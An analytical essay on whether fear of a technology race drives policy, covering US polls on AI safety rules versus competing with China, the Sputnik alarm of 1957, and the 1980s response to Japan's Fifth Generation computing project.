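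In March 2025, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, it asked 2,702 voters to make a similar choice, but this time the question said that America might lose its lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority still chose stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. The two questions differ too much to show a trend.

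The March 2025 survey also found majority support for keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. These voters cared about the competition, but they may not believe that safety rules would make the United States lose it. Someone who doubts that trade-off can choose stricter rules in a poll without feeling that they have given anything up. They might answer differently if a law visibly drove a leading company abroad. Forced-choice polls are good evidence against the claim that voters demand deregulation to beat China, but weaker evidence that voters would accept losing.

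### Who asks, and how

In the control group of the 2018 experiment, 49 percent agreed that America should "invest more" so as not to "fall behind" China, and almost exactly the same share agreed that it should "cooperate with China" to avoid an arms race. The same people answered both questions, and across the whole sample their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A pollster could therefore have accurately reported either result alone, as evidence of support for competition or for cooperation.

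A poll's sponsor therefore matters. A March 2026 poll found AI guardrails and copyright protection more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign sponsored it, according to the Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). This coalition of creative organizations includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it has a clear interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI, sponsored an earlier poll, reported by TIME, that found large majorities in both parties skeptical of racing China without domestic rules.

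ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices in a poll about AI and jobs. The same complaint would apply to some questions about China, since asking people to choose between stricter rules and the lead assumes that a country can't have both. Reassuringly, polls without an advocacy sponsor have found similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A race message could reduce that support substantially without producing a majority against the standards.

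### Why officials might listen when voters don't

Competition with China is a main driver of national AI policy, as Jones points out, even though voters prioritize guardrails. President Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. So the race frame may influence decision-makers without persuading the public.

Officials can differ from voters on AI partly because few people choose candidates based on the issue, so an official who ignores their weakly held opinions will probably lose few votes at the next election. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress, commissioned the poll for his new organization. The result is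 more believable because the organization had little to gain from finding that voters ranked its issue last.

Officials also hear different arguments than the public does, because company lobbyists and security advisers talk to them far more often than to ordinary voters. Some of what officials hear may be true but unavailable to the public, such as intelligence about Chinese military programs, so the gap between officials' and voters' views doesn't prove that voters are right. It also doesn't prove that the race frame persuaded officials, since some of them may have opposed regulation already.

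Surveys of people with power could help separate these explanations, but the most relevant one covers only local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and Washington imposed its first big restrictions on chip sales to China. More talk of rivalry evidently didn't stop support for regulation from rising, although it might have risen further without such talk.

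The survey is limited as evidence about officials in Washington. Hatz and colleagues did not include state or federal officials, finished a year and a half before DeepSeek released R1, and didn't test a race message. Fifty-seven percent of their respondents thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. The officials whom AI companies lobby about China may think differently.

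AI researchers, another influential group, seem to have worried less than the public about rivalry with China. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that they rated the importance of reducing risks from US-China competition at 1.8 out of 3 on average, while the public had rated it at 2.5. But the question asked whether technology companies and governments should manage these risks carefully, so some researchers may have taken the danger seriously but doubted that those institutions could help.

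The public may still adopt its leaders' view. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that when an issue divides the parties, people tend to adopt the position of their own party's politicians. Pew found the beginnings of such a divide. In its survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for America to lead in AI. Republicans have heard their president call for global dominance in AI since at least July 2025, but in September 2026, 54 percent of them told AP-NORC that the technology was developing too fast.

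## What did the Sputnik alarm of 1957 change?

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, politicians and editors described a national emergency, but most Americans stayed fairly calm. The alarm still led to a great deal of spending and to agencies that outlived it, although Congress was often enlarging or speeding up what officials had already planned. Its effects on nuclear danger were mixed. It brought scientists into the White House who helped stop nuclear testing for almost three years, but it also fed a false belief that the Soviet Union was gaining a huge lead in missiles.

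### Who called it a race

Sputnik was a polished metal ball that weighed 184 pounds and carried a radio transmitter. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, but Americans had assumed that theirs would go first. On the evening of October 4, 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower's press secretary said the administration had never thought of its satellite program "as one which was in a race with the Soviets". But Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, called the launch more proof of "growing Communist superiority in the all-important missile field" and blamed Eisenhower's thrift, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a study of the president's leadership.

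The launch showed that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to put a satellite into orbit, and so to carry a warhead a very long way. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged people to draw that conclusion. But Soviet engineers had built such powerful rockets partly because they could not yet make their equipment small and light. Their warheads did not fit inside the missile's nose cone, and their guidance systems were too inaccurate to hit a target reliably.

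American newspapers mostly missed this distinction. Wilkinson finds in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that within 48 hours they were presenting the satellite as evidence that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Robert Hotz, editor of the defense magazine *Aviation Week*, wrote of a "technological race" and called for a congressional investigation. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the Russians had "the ultimate weapons".

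Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, did the most to turn the alarm into a political program. According to NASA's history of the period, an aide later recalled that Johnson began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. He opened hearings on November 25 in a subcommittee he chaired, which kept the issue away from Symington, a likely rival for the 1960 presidential nomination. In January 1958 he told Democratic senators that an "urgent race" for outer space had begun, and that the winners would be "masters of infinity" with "total control over the earth". Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, considers Johnson's concern legitimate but adds that Johnson also saw a political opportunity and exploited it.

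A secret government study added to the pressure. In April 1957, six months before the launch, Eisenhower had appointed the Gaither committee to consider a $40 billion proposal for bomb shelters. The committee went well beyond shelters. In November it warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959, and it recommended increasing the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Its most urgent proposals would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. The findings leaked within weeks, and the *Washington Post* reported that the country was in "the gravest danger in its history".

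Eisenhower tried to slow the reaction to Sputnik. At a press conference on October 9, he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", but he weakened the effect by admitting he wished the country were further ahead in missiles. On November 3, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. Four days later, Eisenhower told a television audience that the free world was still stronger overall and that the country could afford a sound defense only if it kept a sound economy.

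Eisenhower had good reasons for confidence that he could not share. Since 1956, American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, and their pictures showed that the Soviets were still testing their long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, suggested telling the public about the flights, but Eisenhower would not risk the program. He also knew that the United States could have gone first, because his deputy defense secretary told him on October 8 that the army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier. The administration had instead chosen a new rocket, Vanguard, so that it could share the scientific results openly and avoid distracting the missile engineers. Vanguard exploded in front of the press on December 6, and an army rocket put up the first American satellite on January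 31, 1958.

The historian Robert Divine, quoted in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, thinks that later events justified Eisenhower's refusal to act hastily, but that Eisenhower failed to convince Americans they were safe. This failure is easier to understand given that anyone could hear Sputnik's signal on a radio, while the best evidence against panic came from U-2 flights and was classified.

### Did the public panic?

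Launius writes that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the American mood on October 5 and compares the shock to Pearl Harbor. Another historian, Yanek Mieczkowski, argues that the "vast majority of Americans did not panic" and that "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, generated the crisis. Polls from the time mostly support his view.

*American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records an October 1958 seminar in Washington at which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed many of the polls on Sputnik. In one national company's poll, 13 percent of respondents believed America had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. Gallup asked people in Washington and Chicago whether the satellite had damaged American prestige, and only half said yes.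 Sixty percent expected Americans to make the next great advance. A reporter who went to Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people typically responded with a grin and a joke.

Some of this calm came from not knowing much about satellites. In Baltimore, only about 17 percent of people had a realistic idea of what one was, and heavy news coverage barely changed that. Reporters weren't much better prepared. The historian Walter McDougall, quoted by Wilkinson, compares the public to students of a new professor who "kept one chapter ahead in the textbook". So the polls show that most people were not frightened, but not that they had weighed the military evidence and found it reassuring.

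People could also accept the critics' explanation without sharing their fear. In a survey by the pollster Claude Robinson, 40 percent had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought, and four in five believed that America was ahead of the Soviet Union, level with it or soon to catch up. When asked why the country was behind in missiles, 69 percent blamed science education and 67 percent blamed complacency. Politicians who wanted money for science teaching were therefore addressing a public that mostly agreed science education was a problem.

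The fall in Eisenhower's popularity in 1957 is weaker evidence of panic over Sputnik than it looks. Gallup recorded a drop from 79 percent in January to 57 percent in November, but the economy was struggling, and in September he had sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce the integration of a school. Robinson concluded that Eisenhower's popularity had dropped during the summer and that Sputnik did not reduce it further.

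Michael concluded that "if there was any trauma", it happened in Washington. Policymakers assumed from the newspapers that the public was as excited as the editorials, and they acted on that assumption. Even Eisenhower told his National Security Council in November that he had information that fear had "pervaded the population".

Officials had better reason to worry about opinion abroad. Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that allies feared a shift in the military balance and that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. The agency's job was to improve America's image, and it called its evaluation preliminary. Still, the two countries were competing partly for prestige, and the Soviet Union had gained some.

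### What the money shows

Spending by the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research and science education, gives the clearest comparison of before and after Sputnik. Fiscal 1958 began in July 1957, three months before the launch, so fiscal 1959 was the first year that Congress planned entirely after it. These are the foundation's own figures, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Research | Education | Total, including administration |
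|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| 1957 | 22.0 | 14.3 | 38.6 |
| 1958 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 49.5 |
| 1959 | 66.3 | 61.3 | 132.9 |
| 1960 | 88.4 | 63.7 | 158.6 |
| 1961 | 104.0 | 63.4 | 175.0 |

Spending jumped sharply in both 1957 and 1959, and Sputnik cannot have caused the first jump. If spending had grown in fiscal 1959 at the previous year's rate, it would have reached about $63 million. At the 1957 rate, it would have reached about $120 million. The alarm could therefore account for anywhere from $13 million to $70 million of fiscal 1959 spending.

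The higher estimate is more plausible. Mazuzan, the foundation's official historian, reports in *The National Science Foundation* that its appropriation had leveled off at $40 million for fiscal 1958, so another doubling was not obviously coming. But Mazuzan also shows that many of the plans were ready before Sputnik. By the summer of 1957 the foundation was funding teacher-training institutes in all but five states. In June it had recommended cautious federal support for university laboratories, partly because the baby boom would soon fill them. Mazuzan writes that Sputnik "merely" pushed the government faster along a course the foundation had already set.

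The National Defense Education Act has a similar history. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to put more emphasis on mathematics and science. They did this because science teaching was easier to win support for than school construction, not because of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower wanted federal money to build classrooms, but desegregation amendments had complicated his bills for two years, and the fight over Little Rock made another attempt look hopeless.

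Folsom gave his account afterward, when having seen the need early reflected well on him, but the trouble over desegregation is well documented. By the time he presented his plan to the cabinet, Sputnik was in orbit. Eisenhower sent Congress a four-year program costing $1.6 billion, some of it for the National Science Foundation, and signed the act on September 2, 1958. Without Sputnik, Eisenhower would probably still have proposed a science education bill, but it might have been smaller, and the Senate might have blocked it.

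The alarm did not get supporters of federal student aid everything they wanted. Eisenhower's bill included 10,000 college scholarships a year, the kind of aid Carl Elliott had sought since 1948. The House removed them and put the $120 million into student loans, which Eisenhower preferred anyway because he thought borrowing encouraged self-reliance. A sense of emergency could get a law through Congress, but politicians still disagreed about what the government should give away, much as they had before.

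The Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) owed more to the alarm, which led to its creation, although a good part of its first work was already under way. The army, navy and air force had their own missile and satellite projects, including an air force reconnaissance satellite meant to replace the U-2. Many critics blamed rivalry between the services for America's late start, and in early 1958 senators introduced bills that would have taken space policy out of the president's hands. The administration responded by putting all military space work under ARPA. It later also gave the agency early research on the most speculative weapons.

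NASA is the institution we can most firmly attribute to the alarm, because President Eisenhower initially argued against a civilian space agency. On February 4, 1958, he told Republican leaders in Congress that space should stay with the Defense Department, adding, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Later that day he asked his new science advisers to study the question. They recommended building a civilian agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied flight since 1915 and had begun to work on space. Eisenhower agreed in March, Congress acted quickly, and NASA opened on October 1.

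The United States might eventually have created a civilian space agency without Sputnik, since it was already preparing to launch satellites. But it is hard to see why a reluctant Eisenhower would have founded one in 1958. Making the agency civilian was also a form of restraint. The historian Alex Roland, who introduced *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (Lester, 1986), explains that Eisenhower and his scientists wanted to stop the military establishment from growing further and to keep space from becoming a military domain.

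### A gap that did not exist

Critics soon warned of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, is usually credited with coining the phrase in 1958. The Soviet Union was perhaps a few months ahead in developing an intercontinental missile, but it was nowhere near having hundreds of them ready to fire.

Eisenhower had also increased spending on missiles, from $3 million in 1953, his first year in office, to $1.4 billion in 1957. In December 1957 his science adviser, James Killian, reported that American progress was satisfactory and even "impressive", and that the country was behind only "because we started much later".

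Eisenhower had told Killian and his defense secretary that he did not want to spend money in response to public pressure, but the defense budget still went up by about $2 billion. *Eisenhower for Our Time* attributes the increase to Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic claims of a gap. This is unusually good evidence that the alarm affected spending, because Eisenhower approved the increase even though he thought the facts did not justify it. However, he kept the increase below the lowest annual figure that the Gaither report called for.

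It is harder to say how much Sputnik contributed to the missile gap scare. Before the launch, the Gaither committee was already at work and the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of a long-range missile. Americans had also believed in an imaginary "bomber gap" a few years earlier, before there were any satellites, and the air force used it to justify a huge increase in its bomber fleet. This suggests that a missile scare was likely even without Sputnik. A 1981 retrospective study quoted by Wilkinson attributes the missile gap scare to intelligence agencies' disagreements about Soviet plans, which "spilled over" into public debate.

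Secrecy prolonged the error. Clifford Furnas, a former Pentagon research chief, told a House subcommittee that Americans would have had more confidence in their missile programs if they had known more about them. The Defense Department began releasing some test results but could not release the U-2 photographs. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, even though officials briefed him on the real situation during the campaign, and he expanded the missile program after taking office. By 1963, officials were asking what had happened to the gap.

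Sputnik probably made the missile gap more believable and more useful to Eisenhower's opponents, and it contributed to the $2 billion increase. Its effect on the later build-up is less certain, because by 1961 a presidential election, rivalry between the armed services and several years of uncertain intelligence had also added to the demand for missiles.

### Scientists in the White House

The alarm also changed who could talk to the president about nuclear weapons. A Science Advisory Committee had been part of the Office of Defense Mobilization since 1951, but it was several layers below the president, and Harry Truman seldom consulted it. Eisenhower met its members in October 1957. The physicist Hans Bethe called the meeting an "unforgettable hour", according to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007). Officials had scheduled it before the launch, but Sputnik made it much more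 important. In November, Eisenhower appointed Killian as his science adviser and moved the committee into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee.

Before Sputnik, the scientists with the best access to the president generally worked for the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs. The new committee included people who disagreed with them. An episode from June 1957 shows why that mattered. Many people were already demanding an end to nuclear tests, mostly because they feared radioactive fallout. Adlai Stevenson had proposed a halt in his 1956 presidential campaign, and more than 2,000 American scientists signed a petition for one that May and June. Then three physicists from a weapons laboratory, including Edward Teller, told Eisenhower about "clean" bombs that would produce little fallout but would need more tests. *Diplomats,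 Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the test-ban negotiations, compares Eisenhower's press conferences on June 19 and June 26 and finds that he became more cautious about a ban.

At a National Security Council meeting on January 6, 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that nuclear tests were hurting America's reputation, and Killian offered a technical study. Bethe led the study group, which had to assess how a test ban would affect each country's weapons and whether the United States could catch the Soviet Union cheating. Most of the members worked on weapons or on detecting tests, and Bethe later said that the majority began as skeptics.

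The group reported in late March, and the full committee then spent three days discussing its findings at an air force base in Puerto Rico. According to the committee's own record, President's Science Advisory Committee (1959), it concluded that a ban would leave the United States "in a position of technical superiority for at least several years", an advantage it could not otherwise keep. The committee therefore wanted a satisfactory agreement as soon as possible after the tests planned for that year.

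The scientists' argument assumed that the United States would keep competing with the Soviet Union. They told Eisenhower that America was ahead in warheads and that more testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. Officials from the Atomic Energy Commission used the same rivalry to argue for further tests, which they said would help the defending side in a war and so benefit the United States more.

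Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests and announced on March 31 that it would stop testing. The announcement was a propaganda victory, and Eisenhower needed a reply. In a letter of April 28, he proposed that experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban. The State Department had drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, and nobody had worked out what to do if Khrushchev accepted. Dulles had considered acceptance extremely unlikely when he made a similar offer earlier in April. Khrushchev accepted on May 9, which surprised most American policymakers.

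The experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. James Fisk, a member of the science committee, led the American delegation, which included two of his colleagues. The Americans and their Soviet counterparts agreed on a system of monitoring stations, and that agreement made political talks hard to avoid. Those talks began on October 31. The United States and the Soviet Union then refrained from testing until September 1961, without a treaty.

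The alarm clearly gave the scientists their access, but its later effects are less certain. Their advice probably helped persuade Eisenhower to consider a test ban separately from broader disarmament, which his government had previously refused to do, and the April letter appears to reflect that advice. But fear of fallout, Dulles's concern about world opinion and the Soviet announcement also pushed him in that direction. Without Sputnik, testing might still have paused, though perhaps later, and Eisenhower would have been deciding with advice mainly from people who opposed a pause.

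The committee did not always push for restraint. It urged vigorous work on solid-fuel missiles, which crews could launch much faster than earlier ones. It also promoted Argus, a series of high-altitude nuclear explosions that the United States carried out in August and September 1958, around the time the Geneva experts were finishing their work. Data from new underground tests then showed that the Geneva monitoring system would miss more explosions than the experts had thought. The committee made this problem public in January 1959, which helped opponents of a ban.

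The same discovery led to what was probably the period's closest equivalent to safety funding. Two panels set up at the State Department's request recommended more research on detecting secret tests, and the government started a program called Vela. It received about $51 million for fiscal 1960 and 1961, roughly 15 percent of what the National Science Foundation spent in those two years. A station in Oklahoma could soon detect quite small explosions more than 2,000 miles away, although telling them apart from earthquakes was harder. In early 1962, American scientists still thought their ability to police a ban on underground tests had improved very little.

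Roland concludes that the committee's arms-control work made "little tangible progress" toward the safer world that Eisenhower wanted. This seems too harsh if an almost three-year halt in testing counts as progress, but the halt had no inspections and nothing to stop either side from ending it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed with nine underground tests that fall. In March 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would resume atmospheric tests too, saying that Soviet leaders would otherwise attribute American restraint to "a failure of will".

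## What did fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computers change?

In the early 1980s, many American politicians and some computer experts feared that Japan, an ally, was about to take the lead in AI. Their fear helped win funding for a billion-dollar American military program and helped change antitrust law, and Britain and the European Community funded large programs of their own. But the officials who designed the American program had other reasons for wanting it and privately doubted that Japan was much of a threat. A group of computer scientists warned against trusting AI with military decisions, but there is little sign that anyone funded work on that problem in response.

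### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and started it the next year. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports a budget of $500 million over ten years. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations of computers by their parts, such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, but MITI wanted the fifth to be distinguished by its ability to reason.

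The project's computers would run logic programs. In logic programming, a person supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, whereas in ordinary programming the person writes out the steps the computer should take. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Yumi is Aiko's mother, and the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother, the computer can infer that Yumi is Ken's grandmother. Harder questions may have millions of possible chains of inference, most of them dead ends, so the project's planners wanted parallel machines, in which many processors would explore different chains at once.

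Scholars describe Japan's aims differently. Garvey stresses that MITI was paying for basic research and planned no commercial products, let alone domination of the world economy. One of the project's main goals was to make computers easier to use in Japanese. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry. Both could be right, since basic research can help a country's companies years later.

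The project produced parallel machines and new programming languages for them. Experts at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois were impressed when they saw the work in 1989, and one told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the Japanese were "pretty much on track". The newspaper also reported that the project had moved away from AI. The project never had commercial success, but that is a poor measure of it because it had planned no products. It also didn't deliver the reasoning machines that Americans had feared.

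### How a research project became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, probably did more than anyone else to alarm Americans about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was loosely based on his own work. He was known for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist, such as a doctor or chemist, by applying rules drawn from that person's knowledge. American AI researchers had lost much of their military funding in the 1970s after failing to keep extravagant promises, and Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the threat of Japan to win it back. In an invited speech in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. As soon as he got home, he began visiting computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

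In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming more important to a country's wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so they thought it had no choice but to dominate the knowledge industry. They concluded that Japan was trying to become the world's dominant industrial power, and that this could leave America as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called a large national response "essential to the national defense".

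This was race framing, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck also described a civilian project in military terms. Their case appeared in the magazine *Creative Computing* the next year as *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), which opened with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and noted that Japanese naval officers had memorized it in the Second World War. Even if they were right about the value of knowledge, it did not follow that one research project would let Japan dominate the industry.

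Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed the book in 1983 and pointed out that its promises were old. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Weizenbaum observed that American experts had been claiming for 25 years to be close to what Japan now hoped to achieve. That was a good reason to distrust the timetable, though it didn't prove that this project would fail too.

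According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the computer community derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He also recommended DARPA, the Pentagon research agency created after Sputnik, as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan. DARPA had long funded his research, so he had a stake in that advice.

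### Was DARPA's program caused by Japan or sold with it?

DARPA's Strategic Computing program spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on chips, computer design and AI, on top of the agency's existing computing budget. Roland and Shiman's history, which DARPA commissioned but later stopped supporting, is the best guide to how the program began. The history is based on interviews and on documents, many of which came from former employees' garages, attics and basements.

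Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, took the idea to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in the fall of 1981. Kahn thought that the government had underfunded computer research in the 1970s and that several lines of work were now ready to produce results. By coincidence, Japan was unveiling the Fifth Generation at the same time.

Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project was not a major threat. He thought Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate, and that its engineers had chosen the wrong technical path. He and Kahn visited Japan and came home convinced it was far behind. But the project gave them what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever". Cooper later recalled, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and said he used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress.

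Successive drafts of the plan support this account, because the rival changed from draft to draft while the three fields that Kahn wanted to fund stayed the same. In September 1982, Kahn proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years. He warned that Japan had overtaken America in memory chips within a decade and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983, he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main rival. DARPA's final plan that October, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at about $600 million over the first five years. Its executive summary justified the spending by the need to fight larger forces and unpredictable enemies, and did not mention Japan.

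Fear of Japan mattered much more in Congress. In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," he said. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more. Roland and Shiman judge that fear of Japan did more than any other argument to persuade Congress to support the program. Congress approved it in a defense spending act that President Reagan signed on December 8, 1983.

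Congress might have approved Strategic Computing even without the alarm over Japan. Reagan was planning to double the defense budget in five years, DARPA had a good reputation in Congress, and Cooper had insisted that the program include something useful for each of the armed services. Some of the alarm was sincere rather than a sales technique. Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's computer science laboratory, said that when he learned of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". Richard DeLauer, Cooper's boss at the Pentagon, was worried too.

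The alarm most likely made Congress more eager to fund something that DARPA already wanted. Kahn already had a proposal, as supporters of federal aid to education did before Sputnik. The first year's budget matched DARPA's request, despite Battista's advice, so there is no clear evidence that fear of Japan made the program bigger than its designers intended.

### Companies, antitrust law and Europe

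American companies began to respond before Congress did. Early in 1982, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings, William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), through which rival companies shared research on chip packaging, software and computer design. Companies that paid for a project had exclusive rights to use its patents for three years. By 1985, MCC had 21 members and an annual research budget of almost $70 million.

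Garvey presents MCC and Strategic Computing as responses that came within months of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. But the Orlando meeting and Kahn's first written proposal both date from 1982, before the book came out. The book could only have helped win support for existing plans, though Feigenbaum's earlier lectures could have influenced the plans themselves.

Companies that shared research with competitors risked antitrust suits, and a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused. One writer cited by Roland and Shiman believes IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC because the Justice Department had recently investigated them. In 1984, Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which reduced the liability of joint research ventures by two-thirds. More than 173 consortia registered between 1984 and 1991.

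The act is the clearest case from these years of Congress relaxing a rule to help American companies keep up with a foreign rival. But the change was limited. Companies still had to pay for any harm they did, and MCC had opened without the law's protection. The act also concerned competition between companies, so it is weak evidence of whether legislators would have relaxed a safety rule for the same reason.

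Japan had invited other countries to take part in its project, and a British delegation of academics, officials and business people went to the Tokyo conference in 1981 to explore joining. Britain instead funded its own Alvey Programme. The European Community started a larger one, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT).

| Program | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|
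| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Ten years from 1982 | $500 million |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| MCC (American companies) | First eight years from 1983 | $300 million |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–1990 | $500 million |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | First five years | $1.5 billion |

Together, the four responses cost about $3.3 billion, more than six times the Japanese budget. This total overstates the effect of the alarm, because governments and companies would have paid for some of the research anyway. Garvey thinks the programs also encouraged one another, with the size of Strategic Computing inspiring ESPRIT. *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes the episode as a global arms race that lasted more than a decade.

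Some experts welcomed the rivalry. In a 1980s paper posted online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the author reported almost unanimous agreement that American dominance in advanced computing was necessary for national security. The author also wrote that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing the world's attention to the need for faster progress.

### Could the military trust AI?

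DARPA offered the armed services three uses for its new computers: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. It admitted that existing computers coped badly with surprises, and it wanted new ones that could adapt on their own. In a recent war, enemy aircraft had approached an automatic radar in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. Engineers took several days to write new software and get it to the radar sites.

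Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. It began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion at Xerox's Palo Alto research center about nuclear war, and became a formal organization in March 1983. In 1984, three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, criticized Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) quotes their warning that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". The three considered this a fundamental limit of all computer systems, and argued against letting AI make decisions when a mistake could be devastating.

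The main question was whether better AI could solve the problem. An expert system follows rules people wrote for situations they foresaw. A typical one had about 2,000 rules, and DARPA was aiming for 30,000, along with better ways of handling uncertain information. More rules would cover more situations, but nobody could list the situations the programmers had missed, or rehearse a nuclear war to find them. DARPA's best reply was that people fail in combat too, because they often have too much information and too little time. That argument is more persuasive for a pilot's assistant, whose advice the pilot can ignore, than for a system that must act before anyone can check it.

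DARPA expected that some systems would have to do that, and wrote that a defense against nuclear missiles would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automation. Reagan had proposed such a defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", in March 1983. At a Senate hearing, two senators asked Cooper whether the president would have time to make an informed decision before the system fired. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, and Senator Joe Biden replied that he did not want the program in the hands of a man like Cooper.

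Cooper privately thought that research on the missile shield would not succeed in his lifetime, so he moved as much of it as he could from DARPA to a separate Pentagon office. This distanced Strategic Computing from the most frightening use of automation, but he did not do it to satisfy his critics.

Two prominent engineers shared some of CPSR's doubts. Frederick Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett ran Mitre, a defense research company. In a December 1984 Pentagon advisory study, both questioned whether AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed extra computing power. Neither tried to stop the program, which was already well under way.

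None of this criticism seems to have led to funding for safety. DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three years, including $159 million on chips, computer design and AI software, $79 million on shared facilities and $48 million on military applications. Its cost summary had no line for reliability or safety. Other budget lines probably covered some reliability work, because the plan called for backup components and tests on a realistic scale. That work was meant to make machines operate as their designers intended, which is a separate task from deciding which choices a machine should never make.

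The new money may also have made criticism harder. Most computer scientists supported Strategic Computing, including some at the Xerox center where CPSR had started, and many hoped it would transform their field. Finn and DuPont report that some CPSR members lost opportunities because the military paid for so much computer science. Roland and Shiman write that CPSR's opposition made the program more credible in the Pentagon.

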